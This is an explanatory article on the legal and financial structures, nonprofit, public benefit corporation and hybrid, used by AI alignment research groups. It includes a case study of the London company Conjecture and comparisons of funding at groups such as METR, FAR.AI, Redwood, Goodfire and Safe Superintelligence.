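# For-profit and nonprofit structures for alignment research

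## What the law lets a charity and a company do

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human goals, values and intentions. Much of it is testing models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour and examining their inner workings, to prepare for future systems that may outperform people at most tasks.

Large AI developers, some universities and a number of small independent organisations do alignment research. Some of the independents are charities. Others are ordinary companies or public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. A few groups are hybrids that combine a nonprofit with a company. The choice of structure affects who can fund the research, what the staff can earn, who owns the results and how readily outsiders believe them.

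### Owners and directors

A nonprofit is an organisation with no owners that may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it. In the United States, state law governs how a nonprofit is formed, and federal law determines its tax status. A nonprofit is exempt from federal income tax only if it meets the conditions in the Internal Revenue Code and, in some cases, files an application (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The relevant exemption for research groups is section 501(c)(3) of the Code, which covers charitable, scientific and educational organisations, among others.

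A charity has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it or sell a stake in it. A board of directors runs it, and in many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Because there are no shareholders to sue a board that breaches these duties, enforcement falls mostly to the state's attorney general. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this point about OpenAI in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024). She said that once the attorneys general of California and Delaware took an interest, somebody besides the nonprofit itself was speaking up for it. OpenAI is very large, however, and a small research charity may well never hear from an attorney general.

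A company belongs to its shareholders, who normally elect the board. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and courts expect any concern for others to ultimately serve stockholders' value. The founders of the classified-ads site craigslist adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to preserve the site's community-minded culture. A Delaware court cancelled it under this rule in 2010. British law is a little looser. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. If a company's constitution sets a different purpose, the section requires directors to promote that purpose instead.

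The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit corporation under the state's ordinary company law, with a few extra requirements. Shareholders own it and elect the board, as in any other Delaware corporation. The main difference is that its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit in the charter and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

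### Surplus and the ban on private inurement

A charity may take in more money than it spends, but it may not give the surplus to insiders. Lawyers call this rule the ban on private inurement. According to *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, a guide from the US tax agency, the IRS, no part of the organisation's net earnings may go to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual. The IRS treats anyone with a personal and private interest in the organisation's activities as an insider. For example, if an alignment charity pays twice the market rent for an office owned by a founder on its board, the extra rent is inurement.

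The agency treats private benefit as a separate and wider problem. Any person or organisation can receive it, insider or not, and it need not be money. A charity that provides substantial private benefit may lose its tax exemption. This matters for alignment groups because some of their most useful work, such as finding flaws in a commercial model, also helps the company that sells it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that does this kind of testing, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising private actors.

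Neither rule stops a charity from paying reasonable salaries. Reasonable pay depends on what comparable employers pay for comparable work, so a charity can offer a machine-learning researcher far more than a typical charity worker earns. If an influential insider gets more than fair value, through pay or any other deal, he owes a tax under the Code of 25 per cent of the excess, and of 200 per cent if he does not correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe tax too. A charity also has no shares to give its staff, so it cannot offer the form of pay that startups rely on most.

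A charity may legally take in more than it spends and use the surplus to cover later shortfalls. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which draws on the tax filings of an AI safety nonprofit in California, shows income of only $22,100 in 2024 and spending of $2.92 million. Redwood Research still reported assets of $6.56 million and almost no debt, a reserve it could only have built by taking in more than it spent in earlier years.

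A company may pay its surplus out as dividends, use it to buy back shares or put it into the business. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends. Their shareholders hope to gain by selling their shares later at a higher price, and no law caps that gain. The Delaware provisions for PBCs do not limit dividends or what an investor may earn either.

### Raising money

Donors to a 501(c)(3) can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. The status also opens doors at foundations. Elizabeth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, mentioned that various grantmaking organisations fund only or mainly 501(c)(3)s; she founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. A charity can also borrow, sign contracts and charge fees. It cannot sell shares, and so it has no way to raise venture capital, which is investment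 in young companies in exchange for shares. (A private foundation can put money into a company, but only under tighter rules.)

501(c)(3) status also limits political activity. An organization with this status may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities, and it may not take part in campaigns for or against candidates. A group that mainly wants to push for AI legislation therefore needs a different legal structure. Companies face no such limit on lobbying.

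Companies raise money from investors, lenders and customers. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their potential use in cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and millions of dollars in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, had reportedly raised a total of $8 billion by late 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* PBCs can raise money in all these ways. The only extra requirement is that a PBC must tell people who acquire new shares that it is a PBC, unless its name makes that plain or it is selling registered shares to the public.

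### Closing down

When a company closes, it pays its creditors first, and its shareholders divide whatever remains. Investors who hold preferred shares often get their money before founders and staff. A PBC follows the same order because Delaware's special provisions for PBCs contain nothing about dissolution. The public benefit in its charter gives no charity or member of the public a claim on the remaining money. Founders who want a different outcome have to write it into the charter.

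US Treasury regulations make it a condition of 501(c)(3) status that a charity's assets stay dedicated to charitable purposes. If the charity dissolves, whatever is left after its debts are paid must go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use. The same principle protects the assets while the charity operates, since selling them to a company for less than they are worth would give the buyer a private benefit. The Delaware Code also bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation, the usual form for a charity there, from merging with a public benefit corporation (PBC).

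A founder can turn a company into a charity by giving its assets away, but turning a charity into a company requires someone to pay for the charity's assets. This matters to anyone starting an alignment group as a charity that might later become a company.

### Fiscal sponsorship

Setting up a charity takes months of paperwork, followed by yearly filings. Many new projects avoid this at first through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes on the project and receives grants for it. Donors give to the sponsor and get the usual tax deduction. The sponsor keeps legal control of the money, is responsible for how it is spent, and typically takes a percentage of it as a fee. In the fullest form, the sponsor also employs the staff and signs the contracts, so the project has no legal existence of its own.

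FAR.AI worked this way for most of 2022, under the charity Players Philanthropy Fund, before it incorporated that October. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that developed at Yale and Oxford, relaunched as an independent nonprofit with sponsorship that GovAI described as temporary from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. It left its sponsor to become a PBC, a change it announced in January (Apollo Research, 2026). The company hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, then paid the nonprofit that amount for it. The nonprofit's remaining funds are to go on its original mission, for example on building up the field of AI evaluations. Because a charity's assets must stay in charitable use, leaving a sponsor to form a company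 is slower and more expensive than leaving to form a new charity.

### The nearest UK forms

In Britain, several kinds of organisation can have charity status. An organisation in England and Wales qualifies if all its purposes are charitable and for the public benefit, and it must generally register with the Charity Commission once its income passes £5,000 a year. Its trustees must further those purposes and are usually unpaid. Gift Aid partly serves the purpose of the American deduction by letting the charity reclaim 25p in tax on each pound that a UK taxpayer gives.

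Many registered charities are companies limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, and its members promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. The form alone does not forbid paying profits to members, so nonprofits normally put a ban in their articles of association, the company's rulebook. A company limited by guarantee that is not a registered charity gets no charitable tax reliefs.

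The community interest company, or CIC, falls between a charity and an ordinary company and is meant for social enterprises. A public regulator must be satisfied that its activities benefit the community. It may issue shares, but its total dividends may not exceed 35 per cent of distributable profits, and under an asset lock most of what remains at closure must go to a charity or another CIC. A CIC cannot also be a charity. The dividend cap and asset lock make the form nearly unworkable for a venture-backed research group, since investors would have little claim on the company's growth. The British CIC is much stricter than the Delaware PBC, which does not limit investors' returns.

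### Legal form and source of income

The law does not require nonprofits to rely on donations or companies to rely on sales. FAR.AI consults for governments, standards bodies and companies that build leading AI models, and puts the proceeds towards its charitable mission. Its policy, which is stricter than the law, limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10 per cent of the total. METR depends mainly on donations but earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

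Charities can even run businesses unrelated to their purpose. In Chan Loui's example, a charity owns a spaghetti factory through a company, which pays tax like any other and passes the remaining profit to the charity for charitable use. OpenAI is a far larger version of this arrangement, with outside investors as well. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a structure in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC.

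Companies may do research that earns nothing and give it away. *The Economist*, cited by Singh, counted 29 young AI research companies founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. Most of these firms do not specialise in safety, so the figures are weak evidence about alignment groups, but they show that investors have funded research long before there was anything to sell. Philanthropists can also pay for research inside a company. Apollo Research expects them to keep funding part of its research and its governance work now that it is a PBC.

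### Organisations by present legal form

An organisation's name is a poor guide to its legal form. Delaware lets a PBC leave "PBC" out of its name, and the duty to give notice covers people who acquire shares but not customers. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, contracts with customers as "Goodfire AI, Inc." in its *Silico Terms of Use*, but a press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online describes it as a research company and public benefit corporation. So "Inc." alone does not rule out PBC status. Safe Superintelligence describes itself only as an American company. Irregular began as Pattern Labs Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Neither firm's website mentions a public benefit charter.

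The nonprofits are easier to classify. Redwood Research calls itself a nonprofit in *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, and METR does so on its website. ProPublica's database of tax filings, where METR's page is titled *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists gifts to both as tax-deductible.

| Organisation | Present legal form | Known sources of money | Source for the form |
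|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Donations; a small contract with the European AI Office | METR; ProPublica |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Mostly reserves in 2024 | Redwood Research; ProPublica |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Donations; consulting fees, with those from for-profit AI developers capped at 10% of revenue | *We are committed to transparency* |
| Apollo Research | PBC since 2026 | Venture investors; some philanthropy | Apollo Research |
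| Goodfire | PBC | Customers of its Silico platform, among others | Venture Capital Access Online |
| Irregular | Company; PBC status not stated | Venture investors; customers | SiliconANGLE |
| Safe Superintelligence | Company; PBC status not stated | Investors | Safe Superintelligence |

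## Conjecture: an alignment company from 2022 to 2026

Conjecture was a London company that did alignment research from 2022 to 2026 and hoped to pay for it with venture capital and software products. Its founders publicly explained why they chose to form a company. A year later, anonymous critics published a long attack on Conjecture that covered its ownership and its plans for making money.

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in late 2021 and announced it in April 2022. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open-source language models, and most of the early staff came from there. Alfour had run a firm of more than 30 people that developed infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

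### Why the founders chose a company

In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) described a for-profit company with products on the market as the best option the founders had considered. They expected this structure to let them raise investment quickly and keep as much freedom as possible to expand their alignment research. If many investors were interested, the founders could pick those who supported the mission and then offer researchers the security to develop an idea over several years. The founders also said they kept complete control of the company.

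The announcement named seven backers, all individuals, including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. People who invest their own money can more easily accept a lower return for a cause they like than a venture fund can, because the fund's clients expect a profit.

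The founders' argument depends on having more willing investors than the company needs, because a startup with only one offer usually has to take it, even if the investor dislikes its mission. Conjecture seems to have had a choice of investors when it first raised money in early 2022, but it had much more trouble raising money later.

### Perez's three objections

The day after the announcement, Adam Shimi, who was about to run Conjecture's incubator for independent researchers, invited questions on the forum LessWrong in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Leahy answered most of them. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked why products would help and gave three reasons to doubt that they would.

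One objection was that the company did not need investors' money. Perez thought that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, already had plenty of funding available for AI safety, and that a group could get it from sources like FTX without building a product. Leahy replied that FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, had not existed when the founders were starting out. He had found that existing grantmakers, such as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, imposed more requirements and conditions than Silicon Valley investors. They were good at making small and medium grants, but he wanted an eight-figure sum. They were generally not interested in giving that much, especially to an unproven team with unusual research ideas, although he thought this was starting to change.

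Leahy was probably right about how hard each kind of money was to get, but the comparison is less clear over a longer period. A grantmaker's conditions usually end with the grant, while an investor, even one who asks few questions at the start, owns part of the company until they sell their shares or the company closes.

Leahy also called his reasoning a "contingent truth", saying that Conjecture's strategy would of course change if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered contracts worth $200 million a year for alignment work. That was 20 times the roughly $10 million Conjecture raised in all of 2022. He told another questioner that within five years he wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each working on a different approach to alignment. Few charities could hope to raise that much in donations, so his argument for a company rested partly on his aim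 to grow very large very quickly.

Perez also objected that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain. Leahy planned to sell online subscription software that ran on the models Conjecture was already training for research. Product teams could work largely independently of the machine-learning engineers, so he did not expect products to take people away from alignment. He thought products would bring in much more money than the company would otherwise have. The founders had not yet decided what to sell, but Leahy expected this to be easy because AI was advancing so fast.

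Perez's remaining worry was that profitable products are especially likely to speed up the race between AI developers, in which companies move faster than is safe for fear of falling behind. Leahy answered that the AI systems of the time already had unlimited potential for new products, so Conjecture would only have to keep up with the field and would compete by building and testing product ideas quickly. He thought many companies could make large profits this way without competing with each other.

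Perez also asked why the founders had not joined an existing organisation. Leahy said that their research ideas were different enough that joining one would have meant compromises, and that a new recruit could not ask for a team to work on those ideas right away. This explains why they started a new organisation but not why they made it a company, since a new charity would have given them the same freedom over their research.

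Another user, Evan Murphy, asked how long Conjecture had before its investors expected a profit. Leahy gave no date but said the investors cared more about progress than profitability. He said the company would spend its first few months on models and infrastructure, then try several products and develop the most popular ones.

### Who would keep the company to its mission

In the same question session, a user called Ofer pointed out that Conjecture's website described it as an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how other developers could know that it was not competing with them. Leahy admitted that the wording was overzealous and said he would change it. He had no concrete way to prove that Conjecture would not compete, beyond saying so and acting accordingly. He also said that some of the researchers and funders he had consulted before the launch had been concerned about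 Conjecture's for-profit status.

Another user asked what would keep Conjecture working for humanity if it became the first to build an aligned general AI. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good intentions to one another. He called most attempts to do so "security theater" and pledged to remain in control of the company. Ofer then asked whether the other founders would make the same pledge if Leahy alone lacked a majority of the votes, and whether Leahy could hand control to someone else if he had to. Nobody from Conjecture answered him in adamShimi's thread.

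Leahy was therefore relying on founder control, which protects a mission from investors but not from founders who change their minds, run short of money or turn out to be wrong. Conjecture could also have written its mission into its constitution, as British company law allows, or given a board seat to an independent director with a duty to the mission.

### Money, products and a change of research direction

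Conjecture grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023. Besides its own research, it ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers, and hosted two training programmes in London, MATS and ARENA. Critics described this hosting as fiscal sponsorship, although Conjecture was not a charity and could not have offered donors the usual tax relief.

Conjecture's early research was mainly about large language models. Its best-known essay, "Simulators", written by two people who shared the pseudonym janus, presented a language model as a system that can imitate many characters and processes, rather than as an agent with goals of its own. Other staff worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations, and published a long study of a method called the polytope lens. The founders were unhappy with how slowly this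 work had gone, and the team switched to projects of about two weeks, publishing early results as it went.

In November 2022 Conjecture moved from interpretability to a research programme called cognitive emulation. The programme aimed to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in steps similar to human thinking, so that people could follow their reasoning. Conjecture kept many details private under its secrecy policy, so outsiders found the plan hard to evaluate. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers also left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of the most promising work.

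Conjecture released its first product, an online speech-to-text service called Verbalize, in early 2023. The critics found it easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed tests. It also competed with established services such as Otter and Fireflies. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. If that is right, Leahy's plan to keep product work separate from research had only partly succeeded. Even if no researchers worked on Verbalize, the salaries of the people building it came from the same funds as the research until the product covered its own costs.

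According to the critics, Conjecture sought a second large funding round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, aiming to become an alignment research organisation. They said the round largely failed and the company turned back to venture investors. They also believed that its hiring slowed in 2023 mainly because it could not raise enough.

Conjecture confirmed that it had shared its plans in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 regrantors, people the fund trusted to recommend grants on its behalf. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, so Conjecture lost one of the two potential funders that, seven months earlier, Leahy had said could change his strategy.

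### The 2023 critique

The critics published their post anonymously on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023. They had already written about Redwood Research, and they sent Conjecture a draft before publishing. Some of their claims came from people who had asked for confidentiality. In reply to Conjecture, they said that more than 90 per cent of the post came from public information and their own views. Readers could check only the public information.

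Much of the post was about matters other than structure, such as the quality of Conjecture's research, the speed of its hiring and Leahy's record before the company. On structure, the critics understood Conjecture to be a standard for-profit startup whose founders controlled most of the voting shares, while venture investors owned about a third of the company. This fits the founders' claim to be in control, but it also means that investors already had a large stake after little more than a year, and each new sale of shares would normally reduce the founders' stake.

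Changing an English company's articles of association takes 75 per cent of the votes cast, so a third of the votes can also block a change that the founders support. If the investors' shares carried ordinary voting rights, the investors could together have blocked such a change, including one meant to protect the mission.

The critics mainly worried that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. Investors expect impressive results and often get voting shares and board seats. As far as the critics knew, many of Conjecture's backers had little interest in alignment, so the company would need a way to make a profit before it could raise more money.

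The critics then described how this could push a safety company into the race. If Conjecture found a promising product, competitors could copy it and might build a better version on a stronger model. To keep up, Conjecture would have to train a leading model itself or buy access from a leading developer, which would help fund that developer. This challenged Leahy's 2022 answer that Conjecture could profit from existing AI without competing on capabilities. The argument depends on how easy the product is to copy. A company with unusual data, loyal customers or a specialised market might avoid the problem, and the critics accepted that Conjecture could have such a plan, but they saw no sign that Verbalize fitted one.

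The critics also thought Conjecture posed a much smaller risk than Anthropic, a far larger AI developer. They predicted that Conjecture might eventually get stuck working on products and turn to building bigger language models.

Critics of Conjecture proposed a remedy called springing governance. The founders would keep control until a set event, such as signs that artificial general intelligence was near or investment above an agreed amount. Control of the voting shares would then pass to an independent board. Everyone would keep their financial stake, so founders and investors could still profit if the company did well. The critics thought Conjecture compared badly with the OpenAI of the time, where a nonprofit controlled the for-profit company.

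This proposal would have replaced the safeguard Leahy had offered, his own continued control. An investment threshold is easy to check, but people could argue for years about whether general AI was near. The critics suggested that Conjecture choose the board, so the founders could still pick people who agreed with them. An independent board would also still need to raise the next round, as the founders did.

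Some of the critics' most serious claims were about what Conjecture told different funders. They said several sources had described a pitch to venture investors that focused much more on products than the one it gave to effective altruist donors. A commenter on the post who had spoken to current and former staff disputed this. As he understood it, Leahy had been open about wanting to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the investors knew what they were paying for. The critics replied that they were accusing Leahy of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding his interest in alignment. Both sides relied on people they could not name, so an outsider cannot settle the matter. Whether or not Conjecture did so, a company that raises money from both profit-seeking investors and donors concerned about safety has an incentive to emphasise different things to each.

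The same commenter argued that the critics were too confident about what the investors wanted, since they had not asked the investors. Another replied that it was reasonable to assume venture investors want a profit unless there is good evidence otherwise. That is a sensible starting assumption, but it is still a guess about these investors, who were individuals investing their own money.

### Conjecture's reply

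Conjecture's executives called the post a hit piece in a reply that the critics printed in full below it. The executives declined to answer the post line by line, but said it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies they had already dropped and referred to private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. They also said that most of it drew on the August 2022 discussions with the FTX fund and the regrantors, which would make it a breach of confidentiality. The critics denied this, although they removed one account of a private conversation and some figures on growth plans.

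The executives accepted one of the main criticisms, that Conjecture's research output had been weak, and said they had already written about this publicly. They offered to debate anyone in public, to help create a questionnaire about safety plans for all AI organisations, and to publish the August discussions if the other participants agreed. They asked the critics to rewrite the post as questions or make it more balanced. The critics softened the tone in places but did not rewrite it.

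The reply did not mention the investors' stake, the founders' votes or springing governance, but the executives responded indirectly to the argument about profit. They wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because their leaders wanted to, not because investors demanded it. They said the best way to slow the race was to push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies developing it.

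If the executives were right about the leaders' motives, who runs an AI company matters more than its legal form. That would support Leahy's trust in founder control, but it would also make the choice of founders the most important decision, and no one outside the company could correct a mistake. The critics worried more about slow pressure from investors, which can change a company even when its leaders started with good intentions. Both accounts can be true, of different companies or of the same company at different times.

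### Closure in 2026

Conjecture continued for almost three more years. In December 2024 it published a plan for what it called cognitive software and described how this could lead to a good future for AI. Leahy meanwhile became better known as a campaigner. He signed a public call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems in March 2023, spoke at the first international AI Safety Summit that November, and worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

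In a March 2026 retrospective, Leahy said that Conjecture was winding down. He moved to ControlAI, where he had already been an adviser. According to ControlAI's short profile *Connor Leahy*, he is now its US Executive Director and works on policy responses to superintelligent AI.

### How much the company form explains

The company form helped Conjecture start quickly. It raised about $10 million within its first year or so from people willing to back an unproven team, which Leahy had found grantmakers reluctant to do. The money paid for a staff of more than 20 and Leahy's plan to work on several research ideas at once.

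The need for a product was the difficulty that most clearly followed from Conjecture's for-profit structure. Leahy and his colleagues had to find something to sell in a market they had expected to be easy, and critics estimated that a third of the team was working on the product. A charity with the same founders could also have tried to sell software, but it would not have needed to persuade investors that their shares would one day be valuable.

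The weak research is harder to blame on investors. The critics mainly blamed inexperienced leaders, too little outside review and a low bar for publishing, problems a nonprofit can have too. They thought more highly of the research from Redwood, a nonprofit with a similar budget and team size that had also hired many people new to machine-learning research. Redwood might have done better because of its structure, its people or luck, and comparing two organisations can't show which. The staff departures have a simpler explanation, since many of the people who left were working on interpretability and went after the company moved to something else. The critics reported no evidence that investors asked for that change.

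Funders can create similar pressure without owning shares if a research group depends on their grants or computing power to grow. The cloud company CoreWeave, for example, gave EleutherAI computing power and used its models to sell a commercial service. The critics suspected that EleutherAI had produced so little safety research partly because it wanted to please sponsors like CoreWeave.

Timing also mattered, since Conjecture looked for philanthropic money just before FTX, one of the field's largest funders, collapsed. A charity that relied on FTX would have been worse off, because it could not have turned to venture investors instead.

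The founders' choice also became harder to reverse once outsiders had bought shares. In April 2022 Leahy said that a large enough offer from philanthropists would change his strategy. The company could have taken a contract from them and dropped its products, but to become a charity it would have needed its investors to give up their stake or someone to buy them out. By 2026 Leahy was doing policy work, which has no product to sell and no prospect of a return for investors, and he left to do it at a nonprofit.

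## Investors' money, salaries and shares

The backers Conjecture named in 2022 were individuals, but most large investments in startups come from venture capital funds. A fund collects money from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families, typically for about ten years, and has to return it with a profit. Most of the startups it backs will pay back little or nothing. If a fund puts equal sums into ten companies and nine fail, the tenth has to return ten times the investment for the fund to break even. Funds therefore look for companies that could become very large, and they need a way to turn their shares into cash before the ten years run out.

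### How a venture round works

Founders and investors first agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new investment. The company then issues new shares at the price this valuation implies.

In an invented example, a lab's founders and staff hold 8 million shares. Investors value the lab at $20 million, or $2.50 a share, and pay $10 million for 4 million new shares. The lab is now worth $30 million on paper, and the investors own one third of its 12 million shares. The founders have sold none of their own shares, so the whole $10 million is available for research.

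Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, so they get their money back first if someone buys the company. Suppose the invented lab sells for $12 million. The investors get their $10 million back, and the founders and staff divide the remaining $2 million, although they own two thirds of the company. If the lab sells for more than $30 million, the investors do better by converting to ordinary shares and taking a third of the price.

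The investor who leads a funding round often gets a seat on the board. Preferred shareholders also commonly get a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company, creating a new class of shares or changing the charter, even if they hold too few votes to block them otherwise.

The invented lab employs 25 people and spends $250,000 a year on each, including computing and rent. That comes to $6.25 million a year, so its $10 million lasts about 19 months. Raising the next round can take six months, which leaves the founders about a year to produce something that will impress investors. A charity funded by a two-year grant has a similar deadline, but it only has to persuade donors that its work is worth continuing, while the company has to persuade investors that it has become more valuable. If the company has to sell new shares for less than $2.50 each, the founders give up a larger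 part of it for the same money, and the first investors' terms often entitle them to extra shares as compensation.

For a tenfold return, the investors' third must be worth $100 million, and the whole company $300 million. This ignores dilution, the fall in existing shareholders' percentages when the company issues more shares. If the lab sells 20 per cent of itself in each of two further rounds, the first investors' stake shrinks from 33 per cent to about 21 per cent, and the company must be worth about $469 million to give them the same return.

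Investors get their cash when another company buys the lab or when the lab lists on a stock exchange, though they can sometimes sell their shares privately before then. The most likely buyer of a small alignment company is probably a large AI developer that wants its staff and methods. Founders who still control the votes can refuse to sell. Ilya Sutskever turned down Meta's attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, although one of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, then left to work for Meta.

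### Recent rounds at safety companies

Goodfire mainly researches interpretability, a recognised branch of alignment research. The company announced in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it had raised $50 million less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic, which itself builds leading AI models, took part. Goodfire (2026) announced a further $150 million in February, less than a year after the previous round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Rebecca Torrence of Bloomberg put its total funding at $209 million.

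If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, the latest investors bought 12 per cent of Goodfire, and the company would have to be worth $12.5 billion for them to make ten times their money, even without dilution. Interpretability research would have to lead to a very large business. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the company's aim as opening the "black box" to understand and edit what is inside, and Torrence reported that the company was working on retraining AI models. Customers would probably pay more for better models than for an explanation of the ones they have, so Goodfire's investors have a reason to favour the retraining work.

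Irregular mainly sells security testing, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. This work overlaps with alignment research when it examines what a model might do on its own, but most of it concerns misuse and defence. Irregular (2025) announced in September that it had raised $80 million. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported that the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart, with $30 million from Sequoia in the first and about $50 million in total in the second. According to *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025), a source close to the deal said it valued the company at $450 million. Irregular was about two years old, but its revenue made it closer to an ordinary software investment than Goodfire was.

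Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is trying to build a safe superintelligent AI. It presents safety as central to its research, but it has published so little that outsiders cannot tell how much of its work is alignment research and how much is aimed at making models more capable. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which summarised *Wall Street Journal* reporting, said SSI had about 20 employees when investors valued it at $30 billion in 2025, six times its valuation the previous September. It had no revenue and had said it would release no product until it developed superintelligence.

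SSI's next large investor was a supplier, NVIDIA, which makes the leading chips for training AI. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in SSI and would help it increase its computing power about tenfold, but did not disclose the size of the investment. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, put it at about $5 billion and suggested that NVIDIA would probably recover the money by selling processors to SSI. The article gave SSI's total funding as $7 billion, compared with *The Economist*'s figure of $8 billion, and its staff as more than 50.

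Globes also reported that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but it gave no source, so this is weak evidence. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said in August 2026 that the company would launch its first language model within days, but Sutskever may simply have decided that a model was ready. Few founders are better placed than he is to make investors wait, so if investors can hurry him, a small alignment lab with enough money for 19 months has little chance of resisting.

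### What the nonprofits spend

The nonprofits have much less money. METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to its tax filing on ProPublica. FAR.AI received $24.3 million that year, three times its 2023 income, and spent $8.6 million, according to Siviq, a website that collects nonprofits' tax data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early theoretical work on alignment and now focuses on policy and public communication, spent $6.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Redwood Research spent $2.9 million.

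| Organisation | Main work | Money coming in | Spending in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability research and products based on it | $209 million since its founding | Not public | Torrence |
| Irregular | Security testing of AI models | $80 million announced in 2025 | Not public | Irregular |
| Safe Superintelligence | Building a safe superintelligence | About $7 billion since 2024 | Not public | Globes |
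| FAR.AI | Alignment research and testing | $24.3 million in 2024 | $8.6 million | Siviq |
| METR | Measuring AI capabilities and risks | $13.6 million in 2024 | $8.2 million | ProPublica |
| MIRI | Policy and communication; earlier, alignment theory | $1.5 million in 2024 | $6.5 million | ProPublica |
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling untrusted AI models | $22,060 in 2024 | $2.9 million | ProPublica |

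The four nonprofits together spent about $26 million in 2024. Goodfire's February 2026 round alone could cover spending at that rate for more than five years. The gap between this one interpretability company and four established research groups is wide, even though the comparison overstates it a little, since companies must also pay for sales and product development and the nonprofits' budgets may have grown since 2024.

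Donations can also arrive quickly, and a charity can make them last. MIRI received nearly $26 million in contributions in 2021, and $1.6 million, $1.2 million and $0.6 million in the next three years. It kept spending between $5 million and $7 million a year and still had $15.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024. A venture-backed company could hardly have drawn on its reserves like this for three years, because its investors would have wanted it to use the money to grow.

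Donations can stop suddenly. Contributions to Redwood fell from $9.4 million in 2023 to less than $10,000 in 2024, and its spending fell from $12.6 million to $2.9 million. Part of the earlier spending went on Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups that Redwood used to run, so the research budget shrank by less than these totals suggest. Even so, the 2023 filing lists four technical staff who left that year.

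### What a charity may pay

A charity may pay what comparable employers pay for comparable work, and Treasury regulations count taxable companies among those employers. The board of an alignment charity can therefore consider AI industry salaries when it sets pay.

The board can also shift the burden of proof to the IRS. If directors with no personal interest in the decision approve the pay in advance, base it on data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time, the IRS must presume that the pay is reasonable unless it finds evidence to the contrary. The data can include salary surveys and written offers to the person from similar institutions. A researcher's offer from an AI company could therefore help the charity justify a higher salary, though the IRS might dispute whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is similar to a charity with 40 staff.

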